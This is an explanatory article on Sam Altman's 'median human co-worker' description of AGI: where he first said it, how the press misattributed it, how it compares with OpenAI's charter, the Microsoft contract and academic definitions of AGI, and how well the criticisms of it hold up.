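# Sam Altman's "median human co-worker" definition of AGI

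## When and where did Altman describe AGI as a median human co-worker?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as chess, but a chess program can only play chess. An AGI could move from one kind of work to another, as a person can. Definitions differ on how broad and how advanced its abilities must be, and Time noted in a 2025 article on Sam Altman that none is universally accepted.

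Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He founded it as a nonprofit in 2015 with Elon Musk and four others, while he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. "We are very much here to build AGI," he told the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, and he called products and services tactics toward that aim. His definition of AGI therefore also describes what OpenAI is trying to build.

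OpenAI's charter formally defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Altman has described it more informally as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Most people first read that description in a magazine in September 2023, but he had already used it in August 2022, to a much smaller audience.

### The interview of August 2022

Altman described AGI as a median human co-worker at Intelligent Future, a day-long summit held by the venture capital firm Greylock. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who was then a Greylock partner and a member of OpenAI's board, hosted the summit with his colleague Saam Motamedi and interviewed Altman there. Hoffman published the conversation on the firm's website as *AI for the Next Era*. Greylock gave the recording date as August 2022 when it rebroadcast the interview after the release of ChatGPT. The video's "Define AGI"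 chapter runs from 27:19 to 28:36, so the whole exchange on the definition took a little over a minute.

Altman began by saying that people's different definitions of AGI cause confusion, according to Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a machine-made summary of the video. He then defined it as a median human co-worker and added details that later quotations often left out. He said such a system could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing", provided the work was "just behind a computer". That included "learning how to go be a doctor" and learning to be "a very competent coder".

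International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* has the longest printed version of these words but wrongly credits them to a different interview. They come from Altman's Greylock appearance. Video Highlight's summary of the Greylock video includes the same unusual phrase about being happy with what a remote co-worker does, in the same answer as the median human comparison.

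Altman spoke to Hoffman before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company's best-known products at the time were GPT-3, a language model that businesses could build on, and the image generator DALL-E. Copilot, a programming assistant made with Microsoft, also came up. Altman thought that a chatbot with a human-level interface could now work, and he expected large companies to grow out of it. But nothing on sale was close to a system that could take any remote job, so his answer described a future system.

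The conversation immediately turned to the social effects of AI: how to share the wealth, who would have access to AGI systems and who would govern them. Altman expected the economic effects to be huge. A hired colleague was a natural measure of AGI, since the discussion was about to turn to what happens when machines can do people's jobs.

Altman seems to have used the description more than once. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, a blog post of 22 January 2023, Miessler reported that Altman had "said multiple times" that AGI meant a fairly intelligent and competent co-worker, and that he had specified a person of median IQ. The Greylock wording does not mention IQ, so Miessler was either describing another occasion or adding his own interpretation of "median". Either way, the idea was circulating among people who followed OpenAI eight months before the magazine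 printed it.

### The profile of September 2023

The description appeared in a long profile of Altman by the features writer Elizabeth Weil in New York Magazine. The profile went online on 25 September 2023 as *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* and ran in the print issue of 25 September to 8 October as *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*.

The co-worker sentence appears early in Weil's profile, in a passage about Altman's character. Weil lists strengths and weaknesses that Altman sees in himself, including that he is "pretty disconnected from the reality of life for most people". She adds that he is sometimes tone-deaf. Her example is that Altman, "like many in the tech bubble", uses the phrase "median human", and she quotes the co-worker sentence to illustrate it. She gives no date or place for the quote, and the profile does not include a question to Altman about what AGI is. Her interview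 with him at OpenAI's office in late August 2023 comes later in the article.

The profile is good evidence that Altman talked this way, but it doesn't reliably show what he meant. Weil was writing about a habit of speech, so she needed only the first half of his answer. The profile left out the remote work, the computer, the doctor and the coder. Readers saw a machine compared to an ordinary person, with no description of the work the machine was supposed to do, and many of them disliked the comparison.

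### Two wrong attributions

Within days, some coverage attributed the sentence to the wrong magazine. Fortune (2023) correctly named New York magazine on 26 September. Two days later, a press article preserved in a notice on a university website, Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), placed the profile in the New Yorker. International Business Times UK compounded the mistake by writing that Altman had made the comments in a recent interview with the New Yorker. The similar names probably explain most of the confusion. The New Yorker's own 2016 interview with Altman, from which Weil quotes, may have added to it.

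Confusing the two magazines matters mainly because it also changes the date. Altman gave the definition before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but anyone who relied on the International Business Times UK version would think he gave it in the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use and GPT-4 was already half a year old. The definition would then sound like a comment on products that people were using at work.

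The other error is about where Altman made the 2022 remark. International Business Times UK, citing Business Insider, gave the right year but wrongly placed the remark in an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. Altman's first conversation with Fridman took place in March 2023, and the phrase "median human" does not appear in The Singju Post's transcript of that conversation, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, for episode 419, is labeled "Sam Altman 2", and the March 2023 conversation was the one before it, so there was no earlier episode with Altman.

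The mix-up could have come from Weil's article. In the same paragraph, a few sentences before the "median human" quotation, she quotes Altman's remarks about himself from the Fridman podcast and names the program. A hasty reader could easily assume that both quotations came from the podcast.

Altman had an obvious opening to repeat his definition when he spoke to Fridman, but he did not. He said that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI". When Fridman asked why, Altman answered that the field was entering a phase in which "specific definitions of AGI really matter", unless people preferred to just recognize AGI when they saw it. He said that GPT-4 did not feel close by that looser test, and that a science fiction novel with GPT-4 as its AGI character would be a bad book.

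His other interviews from around this time were similarly open-ended. He told Loizos in January 2023 that the arrival of AGI would be blurry and gradual, and that people would have "hugely different opinions" about when to declare victory. The published passages of that interview do not mention the median human. In a joint interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, he said that people would have to agree on a definition within the next decade, if not sooner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. These remarks suggest that he did not think he had settled the matter in 2022. The median-human definition looks more like a handy working description than one in which he had weighed every word.

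### What the wording requires of a machine

Altman's full statement is more exact than its famous half suggests. It contains four conditions: median ability, fitness to be hired, work at a computer, and the ability to learn a new job.

The median is the middle value of a ranked group. Among nine translators ranked from worst to best, the fifth is the median, with four below her and four above. Unlike the average, the median isn't affected by extreme cases, so if the best translator became twice as good, the group's average would rise but the median would stay the same. A machine of median ability would match the person in the middle, however good the best people are.

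A median depends on the group being measured, and Altman did not name one. The median professional translator translates well, while the median adult may not be able to translate at all. Hardly anyone ranks in the middle on every ability, so "a median human" is also not a person one could find. In ordinary speech, the phrase more loosely means someone of normal competence. Miessler understood it that way, writing that Altman had in mind a solid performer, not a genius like Mozart or the mathematician John von Neumann.

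The word "hire" implies an employer's point of view. Altman's standard is whether "you'd be happy with" the work, which an exam score does not settle. A new colleague has to interpret vague requests, stay on a task for days or weeks, notice when something has gone wrong, and produce work others can use without redoing it. A system that answers difficult questions very well could still be a poor hire if it needed constant supervision. The standard is also a matter of judgment, since employers differ in what they are happy with.

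A remote co-worker does their whole job on a computer, using messages, documents, calls and software. The definition therefore excludes plumbing, nursing and warehouse work, and a system would not need a robot body to meet it. Altman's later remarks are consistent with this. When Fridman asked him whether an AGI would need a body, he said he did not think so, though he was not certain. The definition still requires a very broad range of computer work, because Altman used the word "anything". A system that could do only a bookkeeper's work would not qualify, however well it did it.

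A doctor is an odd example of someone who works behind a computer, since doctors examine and operate on bodies. Altman probably had medical advice in mind, since he had told Hoffman earlier in the interview that he expected new medical services through chatbots, "where you get great advice". The definition would cover a physician who reads test results and talks to patients by video, but not a surgeon.

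The condition that changes the definition's meaning most is learning. Altman said that an AGI could learn to become a doctor or a coder, as a person can, not that it would already be one. A system that knew enough medicine to pass the licensing exams would not qualify on that ground alone, because its makers might have built that knowledge in, and it might be unable to do a job they had not prepared it for. A system could qualify without knowing any medicine if it were able to learn it. Altman set no limit on how long the learning might take, and human doctors need many years.

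This was a demanding condition in 2022, because language models of that period stopped learning once their training ended. Altman knew this when he gave his definition. In the Greylock interview, he spoke of models that learn continuously as something still to come, and thought they would be a massive step forward.

Including the ability to learn also raises the required skill above what "median human" seems to mean. The median adult is neither a doctor nor a very competent coder. If an AGI must be able to become both, it only starts at the level of an ordinary person and has to reach that of a trained professional. Miessler doubted that a median person could do this, since median IQ is 100 and he thought a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs something closer to 120. If he is right, the median human and the worker who can learn these jobs are different people. It then makes sense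 to give more weight to the jobs, because Altman named them himself but didn't say which group "median" refers to, so the word could mean almost any level of skill.

Even on this stricter reading, AGI does not have to discover anything. A good doctor or coder applies what others have found out, and most people in most jobs never add to scientific knowledge. Altman reserved discovery for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He told Fridman that he would not call a system superintelligence if it could not add significantly to the sum of scientific knowledge.

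## How does it differ from OpenAI's charter and other definitions of AGI?

OpenAI defined AGI in writing more than four years before Altman described a median human co-worker. Its charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the charter unchanged since at least March 2019.

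Altman's definition and the one in OpenAI's charter both judge a machine by the work it can do, rather than by its exam results or its likeness to a brain. They differ in the level of performance they require, the people they compare the machine with, the range of work they cover, and how they treat autonomy and learning.

### Five differences from the charter

Altman's definition requires AGI only to match a person, while the charter requires it to outperform humans. OpenAI did not explain what outperforming means. An employer might well prefer a system that translates contracts just as well as the median translator but takes a minute and costs a few cents. If speed and cost count, a system that only matches people in quality could pass the charter's test, and the two definitions would differ little on this point.

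The charter's comparison group is no clearer than Altman's, since OpenAI wrote only "humans". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which scores definitions of AGI by how well independent judges could apply them, takes the charter to mean the human worker in each occupation. That is the natural reading, since trained people do most economically valuable work. It would require the charter's systems to beat working accountants at accounting, whereas the loosest reading of Altman's sentence would only require a machine to do accounts as well as an ordinary adult.

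Altman's definition covers only remote work, but requires AGI to do "anything" a remote co-worker does. The charter requires only "most" work, but does not exempt physical jobs. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of US wages. A machine that took over all of those jobs and nothing else would fall short of most work, whether measured by jobs or wages. It might qualify if one counted tasks instead of whole jobs, because nurses and builders also spend part of their day on paperwork. OpenAI did not say which measure it had in mind.

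Press summaries often loosen the charter's definition, both in the kind of work it covers and in the performance it requires. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" excludes physical work, and "as well as" allows a system to match humans without outperforming them. These two changes make the charter definition almost the same as Altman's.

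The charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", although OpenAI gave no measure of how much supervision that allows. Altman's description does not mention autonomy, though a colleague who needed constant supervision would not meet it. But ordinary co-workers still have managers and ask questions, and somebody else usually decides what their projects are for. A system that worked as independently as a normal employee would therefore meet Altman's description, but might not count as highly autonomous.

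Of the two definitions, only Altman's mentions learning. The charter's is based on results, regardless of how the systems acquired their skills. It also refers to "systems" in the plural, so several hundred specialist systems might meet it by together outperforming humans at most work, even if none could do another's job.

*Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. Mira Murati gave a version closer to Altman's in their joint interview in October 2023. She described AGI as a single system that could generalize across many digital domains of human work and produce a great deal of economic value. Like Altman, she limited the definition to computer work, but by specifying a single system she excluded the collection of specialists. She also included economic value,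 as the charter does, and did not mention a median person.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A hypothetical system, Temp, shows how far apart the definitions can be. A company can assign Temp to any computer-based job, and it works about as well as the median person in that job. It can learn a new job if given a few months of training material. It works at a human pace and costs as much as an employee's salary.

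Temp meets Altman's standard, even on the strict reading in which the median comes from trained workers, but it fails the charter's. About half the people in every occupation are better than Temp, and it is no faster or cheaper than they are, so it does not outperform humans. If Temp improved until it beat every remote worker, it still couldn't lay bricks or bathe a patient, and whether it met the charter's standard would depend on how one counted "most" work.

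An unusual system could also meet the charter's definition but not Altman's. One example would be a package of 500 specialist systems, some of them running robots, that together outperform people at 60% of all paid work by value. Each runs without supervision, but none can learn anything outside its specialty, and the package does not cover tax law. If the charter's "systems" can qualify as a group, this package satisfies the charter. It fails Altman's standard for two reasons. A remote co-worker might be a tax lawyer, and an employer could not train the package to do a newly created kind of job.

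So a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. In practice, the charter's definition is probably still harder to meet. Engineers who could build machines that outdo people at most jobs would very likely also know how to make a machine learn a new job, so the package of 500 frozen specialists is mainly a theoretical possibility.

### Why the charter's wording had legal weight

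The charter's loose definition of AGI mattered because OpenAI and Microsoft put it in a contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune. In return, it received rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models. The 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the charter's definition almost word for word, but changes "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The singular would make it harder to count a collection of specialized systems as AGI.

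According to OpenAI's page about its corporate structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Fortune (2024) observed that reaching AGI would change everything to OpenAI's advantage.

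The two companies therefore had opposite interests in how high the standard for AGI was set. A standard as low as a median co-worker could have released OpenAI from its obligations years earlier than a strict reading of "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune wrote that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly added a financial condition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the systems also had to generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion. But in the passage Willison quotes from the coverage, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn the money first. Either way, the threshold was remote,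 since OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from any estimate of human ability. It makes sense as a commercial term because it protected the investors' returns from an early declaration of AGI, but it is a poor definition of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

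The companies have since loosened the tie between AGI and their contract in two steps. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Several terms still depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI itself:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
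- OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's IP rights, and its cloud service's right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would remain exclusive until AGI.

The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies had not named the panel's members or published its criteria. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear which definition the panel would use. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition "remains the same", but they did not include it.

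Two months later the question lost most of its importance. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This is an inference, since neither company announced the clause's removal, but the main public terms now depend on fixed dates instead of AGI.

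OpenAI also gave AGI less prominence in its statement of aims that spring, when Altman published new company principles. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the principles focused more on the present than the 2018 charter did.

### Definitions close to Altman's

Researchers compared machines to employees and to ordinary people long before Altman did. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay.

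Nilsson's test covers the same range of work as the charter but sets the required performance at Altman's level. A machine has to do the work "acceptably", a standard an employer might use, much like Altman's "happy with", and does not have to outperform anyone. Nilsson also thought researchers should build general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special program for each. Altman's co-worker who learns to be a doctor or a coder is a very similar idea, but it excludes physical work.

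In a 2010 paper on whether machines might rapidly become far more intelligent than people, the philosopher David Chalmers defined human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The average and the median are different statistics, but they nearly coincide on an IQ scale, so Chalmers's level is in effect the same as Altman's. Chalmers did not need to specify jobs or tests, because human-level AI was only the starting point of his argument that such a machine could help to create a more intelligent one, and so on.

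Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, similarly defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system capable of the whole range of human thought, including the achievements of exceptional people. Legg has suggested testing for minimal AGI in two stages. Examiners would first give the machine a broad set of tasks on which they know how people perform. If it passed, a team would spend months looking for ordinary mental tasks it failed. This search would also be a good check on Altman's "anything". But a typical person cannot practice medicine, so minimal AGI corresponds to the looser reading of "median human" rather than to the trained professional that Altman's examples suggest.

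Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" comes closer to the stricter reading. In it, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rank general AI systems on five levels. The lowest is "Emerging", which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes as matching unskilled humans in non-physical tasks. The highest is "Superhuman", which means outperforming all skilled humans. The second level, "Competent", begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. That is the median, but Morris and colleagues also specify which adults to include. For example, they compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

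Competent AGI must reach this level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so people could still use a very capable system as a tool. Apart from autonomy, "Competent" is the nearest published equivalent of Altman's definition. It also uses the median, excludes physical work and includes learning, and it specifies the comparison group that Altman left out.

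### Higher bars

Some definitions are more demanding than the charter's. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The charter requires only "most" work and leaves the question of cost open. The experts' median estimate for reaching high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but when asked about the full automation of labor, they gave even odds only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. These forecasts predate the advances of 2026.

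An early definition, written in 1997 by the physicist Mark Gubrud and quoted by METR, is also stricter than Altman's. It describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud mentions military operations because he was writing about international security. His condition on the brain's complexity concerns how a machine is built, which an employer has no reason to care about.

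### Measures of something other than work

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. He rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. In his ARC-AGI tests, which consist of small visual puzzles, the test-taker sees a few examples of colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

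Altman's learning condition overlaps with Chollet's definition, but Altman set no limit on the time or material a machine may use to learn. If one machine learns bookkeeping from three textbooks and another needs ten million sets of accounts to become equally good, the employer in Altman's definition would be happy with either, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure. A machine could also do well on Chollet's tests without yet being able to do a single job.

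Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for this by separately scoring ten broad abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, working memory, vision and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system qualifies as AGI at 100%.

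The "well-educated adult" standard is more demanding than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, not just someone with a college degree. The median human would presumably fall well short. But the tests leave out specialized professional knowledge, so a machine could score 100% and still need training before it could do a particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the tests do not directly predict automation.

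"A Definition of AGI" comes closest to Altman's definition in its treatment of learning. One of the ten abilities it tests is storing new information in long-term memory, which a new employee does from the first day. When GPT-5 was scored in 2025, it received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for this ability. Its overall score was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores in this way because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but cannot form new memories. The objection affects the score as a measure of progress but not the definition, because a system can reach the 100% threshold only with full marks in all ten abilities.

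The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | Comparison group | Threshold | Range of tasks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's median human (2022) | Median human, group not named | Match | Anything a remote co-worker does, including learning a job | Whether an employer would be happy with the work |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Humans" | Outperform | Most economically valuable work | None given |
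| Murati (2023) | Human workers | Equivalent to human work | Many digital domains | None given |
| Nilsson (2005) | People in each job | Acceptable work | Most paid tasks | Share of jobs machines can do |
| Chalmers (2010) | Average human | Match | Intelligence in general | None given |
| "Competent" AGI (2023) | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile | Wide range of non-physical tasks | No fixed set of tasks |
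| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | Match | Ordinary mental tasks | Set of tasks, then a search for failures |
| Chollet (2019) | None required | No fixed threshold | Tasks new to the system | ARC-AGI puzzles |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Well-educated adult | 100% on ten abilities | Core mental abilities | Adapted human ability tests |

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The approaches of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet did not support it, and the charter's definition left the question open because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other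 judges might disagree on details. Altman's definition would also have required evidence that the systems could replace workers.

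## What are the objections, and do they hold?

Most of the criticism of the wording appeared within about a week of Weil's profile. On 28 September 2023, Insider (now Business Insider) published comments from Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge. The technology news site Futurism also ran an article quoting both men. The WinePress (2023) reposted that article on 30 September in *Technomaniac Sam Altman Of OpenAI Says He Intends To Replace Normal People*.

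### Does the phrase demean people?

Mittelstadt told Insider that comparing AI even to the idea of a median human was "a bit offensive". Weil had already cited the phrase as an example of Altman being tone-deaf, and Futurism called it "dehumanizing and incomplete" to quantify people in this way. In a post on X that International Business Times UK reproduced, the artist Jon Lam said the phrase had "Eugenics/classist vibes" and argued that AI executives use dehumanizing language so that the public won't care about the people they displace.

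Some of this anger was about things Altman had not said. This Week Health's link to Futurism's article preserves the headline, *Sam Altman Says He Intends to Replace Normal People With AI*, but neither quotation in the article expresses that intention. In the text, Futurism warned more carefully that people with a "median" life could soon be out of a job, and added that this was only one way to interpret Altman's comments. Futurism also found the phrase on many AI blogs and in a CNBC guide to talking about AI like an insider, so Altman was repeating his industry's jargon, which was Weil's point.

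Shevlin gave the best reply when he told Insider that current AI could achieve basically typical human performance, which was "not problematic in itself". People become touchier when the comparison is about intelligence, he said, and they have some good reasons. The median is also an ordinary statistic, and few people are offended when it is used to describe wages. If anything, Altman was generous to ordinary people, because his full answer implies that a person of median ability could learn to be a doctor.

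The phrase "a median human" ranks whole people, whereas a median wage ranks only wages. Altman also put the phrase next to the word "hire", and he heads a company that is trying to build AGI, so it can sound like a judgment of which people are replaceable. The objection is right about the wording but does not affect the content, since "as good as the typical person in the job" would set much the same standard and offend hardly anyone.

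### Can anyone measure it?

Mittelstadt also called the median person "an intentionally vague concept" and said that AI research still had no concrete, measurable comparison with human intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar objection mathematically. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and researchers have not agreed on which tasks to count, how to combine the scores, or how much time and computing power to allow. "Human-level" therefore has no fixed reference point, and Majumdar calls it a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

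Whether an AI system meets the definition depends on which humans it is compared with and what tools they may use. Suppose a system scores 60% on a test of medical diagnosis, while the median adult scores 25% and the median doctor 80%. The system passes if the comparison group is all adults and fails if it is doctors. If the adults may use a search engine and their median rises to 65%, the system fails against them as well.

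Majumdar's solution is to define AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, the weight of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time and other resources. One of the conditions is breadth. If a tester draws tasks at random according to their weights, the system must reach a required score θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the tester will tolerate:

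P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

A system that is good at bookkeeping and bad at diagnosis can meet the definition if bookkeeping gets most of the weight and fail it if diagnosis does. On this view, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the weights.

Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make a system no longer count as AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this for a definition that tolerates some failures. Majumdar moves a share of the weight onto a task the system fails, which is certain to break the condition only if the share is larger than δ. Suppose that δ is 5% and the system succeeds at every task in the original weighting. If the tester moves 4% of the weight onto tasks the system fails, it still succeeds 96% of the time and passes.

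Altman's full answer supplies two of Majumdar's four items. The tasks are anything a remote co-worker does, and the score is whether the employer is happy. If "anything" means that the system must pass at every job, the weights don't matter, but failing at a single obscure job could disqualify it. Altman did not specify a budget.

However, Altman did mention hiring, and an employer's decision to hire serves as a test. A hospital that needs a diagnostician compares applicants with doctors rather than with the general public, so it would turn down the system that scored 60%. The employer supplies the comparison group that Altman left out, much as Google DeepMind's definition does by specifying skilled adults.

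Hiring decisions are still a poor measure of ability, because they also depend on cost, law and public opinion. A clinic might accept a system that scores 60% for a few cents per patient, even though it is worse than the median doctor. Another might refuse one that scores 90% because the law requires a licensed physician. Employers also observe performance only in the jobs they fill, and some mistakes, such as a missed tumor, take years to discover.

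An employer can also replace people with software that lacks a co-worker's general abilities. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, King, the maker of Candy Crush, laid off developers who had just finished building AI tools that generate the game's levels. Those tools took over paid work, but they could not be trained for an unrelated job such as practicing medicine.

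The objection holds against the single sentence that most people read, but it is weaker against the full answer. A tester could make that answer usable by comparing the machine, job by job and at a stated cost, with the people who already do the work. Altman had also explained on stage what work he had in mind, so there is little evidence for Mittelstadt's word "intentionally".

### Does matching performance show understanding?

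Mittelstadt calls treating performance as intelligence a "hugely problematic leap", because it credits "mechanistic models" with agency, comprehension and reasoning. A program might translate a contract correctly without understanding what a contract is.

Altman's definition concerns what a system can do and whether an employer would be happy with the results, not whether the system has a mind. Some other definitions do require a mind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including the philosopher John Searle's 1980 account of "strong AI", in which a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Altman's definition is closer to Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, which explicitly does not require consciousness.

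Futurism encouraged the confusion by reporting that Altman hoped AGI would have roughly the same "intelligence" as a median human, when his own word was "equivalent". But Altman is partly responsible, since "the equivalent of a median human" suggests more than "the equivalent of a median human's work", and the "I" in AGI stands for "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that AI developers choose definitions of intelligence that suit their benchmarks or products, while still benefiting from the word's good associations. They mention researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

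Understanding could still matter to an employer indirectly. A system that translates by matching familiar patterns may handle standard contracts well but fail on one that mixes two legal traditions. A year of employment would probably reveal this weakness, though a short exam could easily miss it. Under Altman's definition, a lack of understanding therefore counts against a system only where it harms the work, which is reasonable for a definition of a co-worker. Mittelstadt's warning applies to people who would conclude from good work that a machine has a mind.

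### Could a median person do the jobs Altman named?

Miessler's doubt about IQ is harder to answer, because the jobs Altman gives as examples may be too hard for the "median human" in his definition. Miessler thought such jobs require an IQ of 120, which only about 9% of people reach, assuming the usual standard deviation of 15 points.

The figure of 120 was Miessler's own estimate, and he gave no data for it. Even if the typical programmer scores 120, many good programmers must score lower. But his general point is hard to dispute, since medical schools turn away many applicants who are well above average academically.

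Applying "median" to the ability to learn could rescue the definition. Miessler thought the key was that an employer could hire this person to learn anything, from paperwork to designing a system. Majumdar's definition of AGI has a similar condition, adaptivity, under which the system must reach the required score on most tasks after a limited amount of practice. That limit could be the amount of training a median person needs.

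Comparing a machine's learning with the median person's works for some jobs. Suppose 100 adults take a bookkeeping course, 80 become competent, and the median person takes five months. A machine that learns as well as the median person should then need about five months' worth of training. But suppose the same adults get free places at medical school and only 30 ever qualify. The median person never becomes a doctor, so there is no median training time for the machine to match. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any job that fewer than half of all people could learn. Medicine, Altman's first example, is very likely one of those jobs.

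"Median" could also describe only the level at which a system starts. Futurism quotes a blog post in which the AI startup Snippet expected AGI to have a median human's capabilities but "retain the potential to become an expert". This reading fits everything Altman said, but "median" then adds very little to the definition, because the hard part is the potential to become an expert in anything, which the median human lacks.

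Majumdar has a more basic objection to the idea that a machine could learn anything. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, so no learner is completely general. This is not a serious problem for Altman's definition, because human jobs are not a random sample of all possible problems. Lawyers, programmers and bookkeepers all rely on language, documents and software made for people, and a machine can carry over much of what it learns from one job to the next.

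Miessler is right that the phrase does not fit the examples, but only one word is at fault. His summary of what Altman meant, "a pretty smart co-worker that you can train to do anything", avoids the problem. So does comparing the machine with the median member of each profession.

### Does it present AI as a substitute for employees?

Under Altman's definition, a machine qualifies as AGI when it could fill a job that a person would otherwise have. Miessler, who welcomed the consequences, pointed out that an AGI would not get tired and that an employer could "hire" a thousand or a million of them. Copies of a machine with only median ability could therefore make up an entire workforce.

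Altman now describes OpenAI's aim very differently. In an X post that LatestLY's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans* covered on 3 May 2026, he wrote that the company wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin reports that he called "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong" because people would find new and more fulfilling work. Later that month, he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more white-collar jobs by then. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong".

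OpenAI took a similar position in a plan published in June. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," OpenAI wrote, adding that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder contrasted this with the company's October 2025 goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and his co-author on the plan, OpenAI's chief researcher Jakub Pachocki, now expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by then, working with its human staff.

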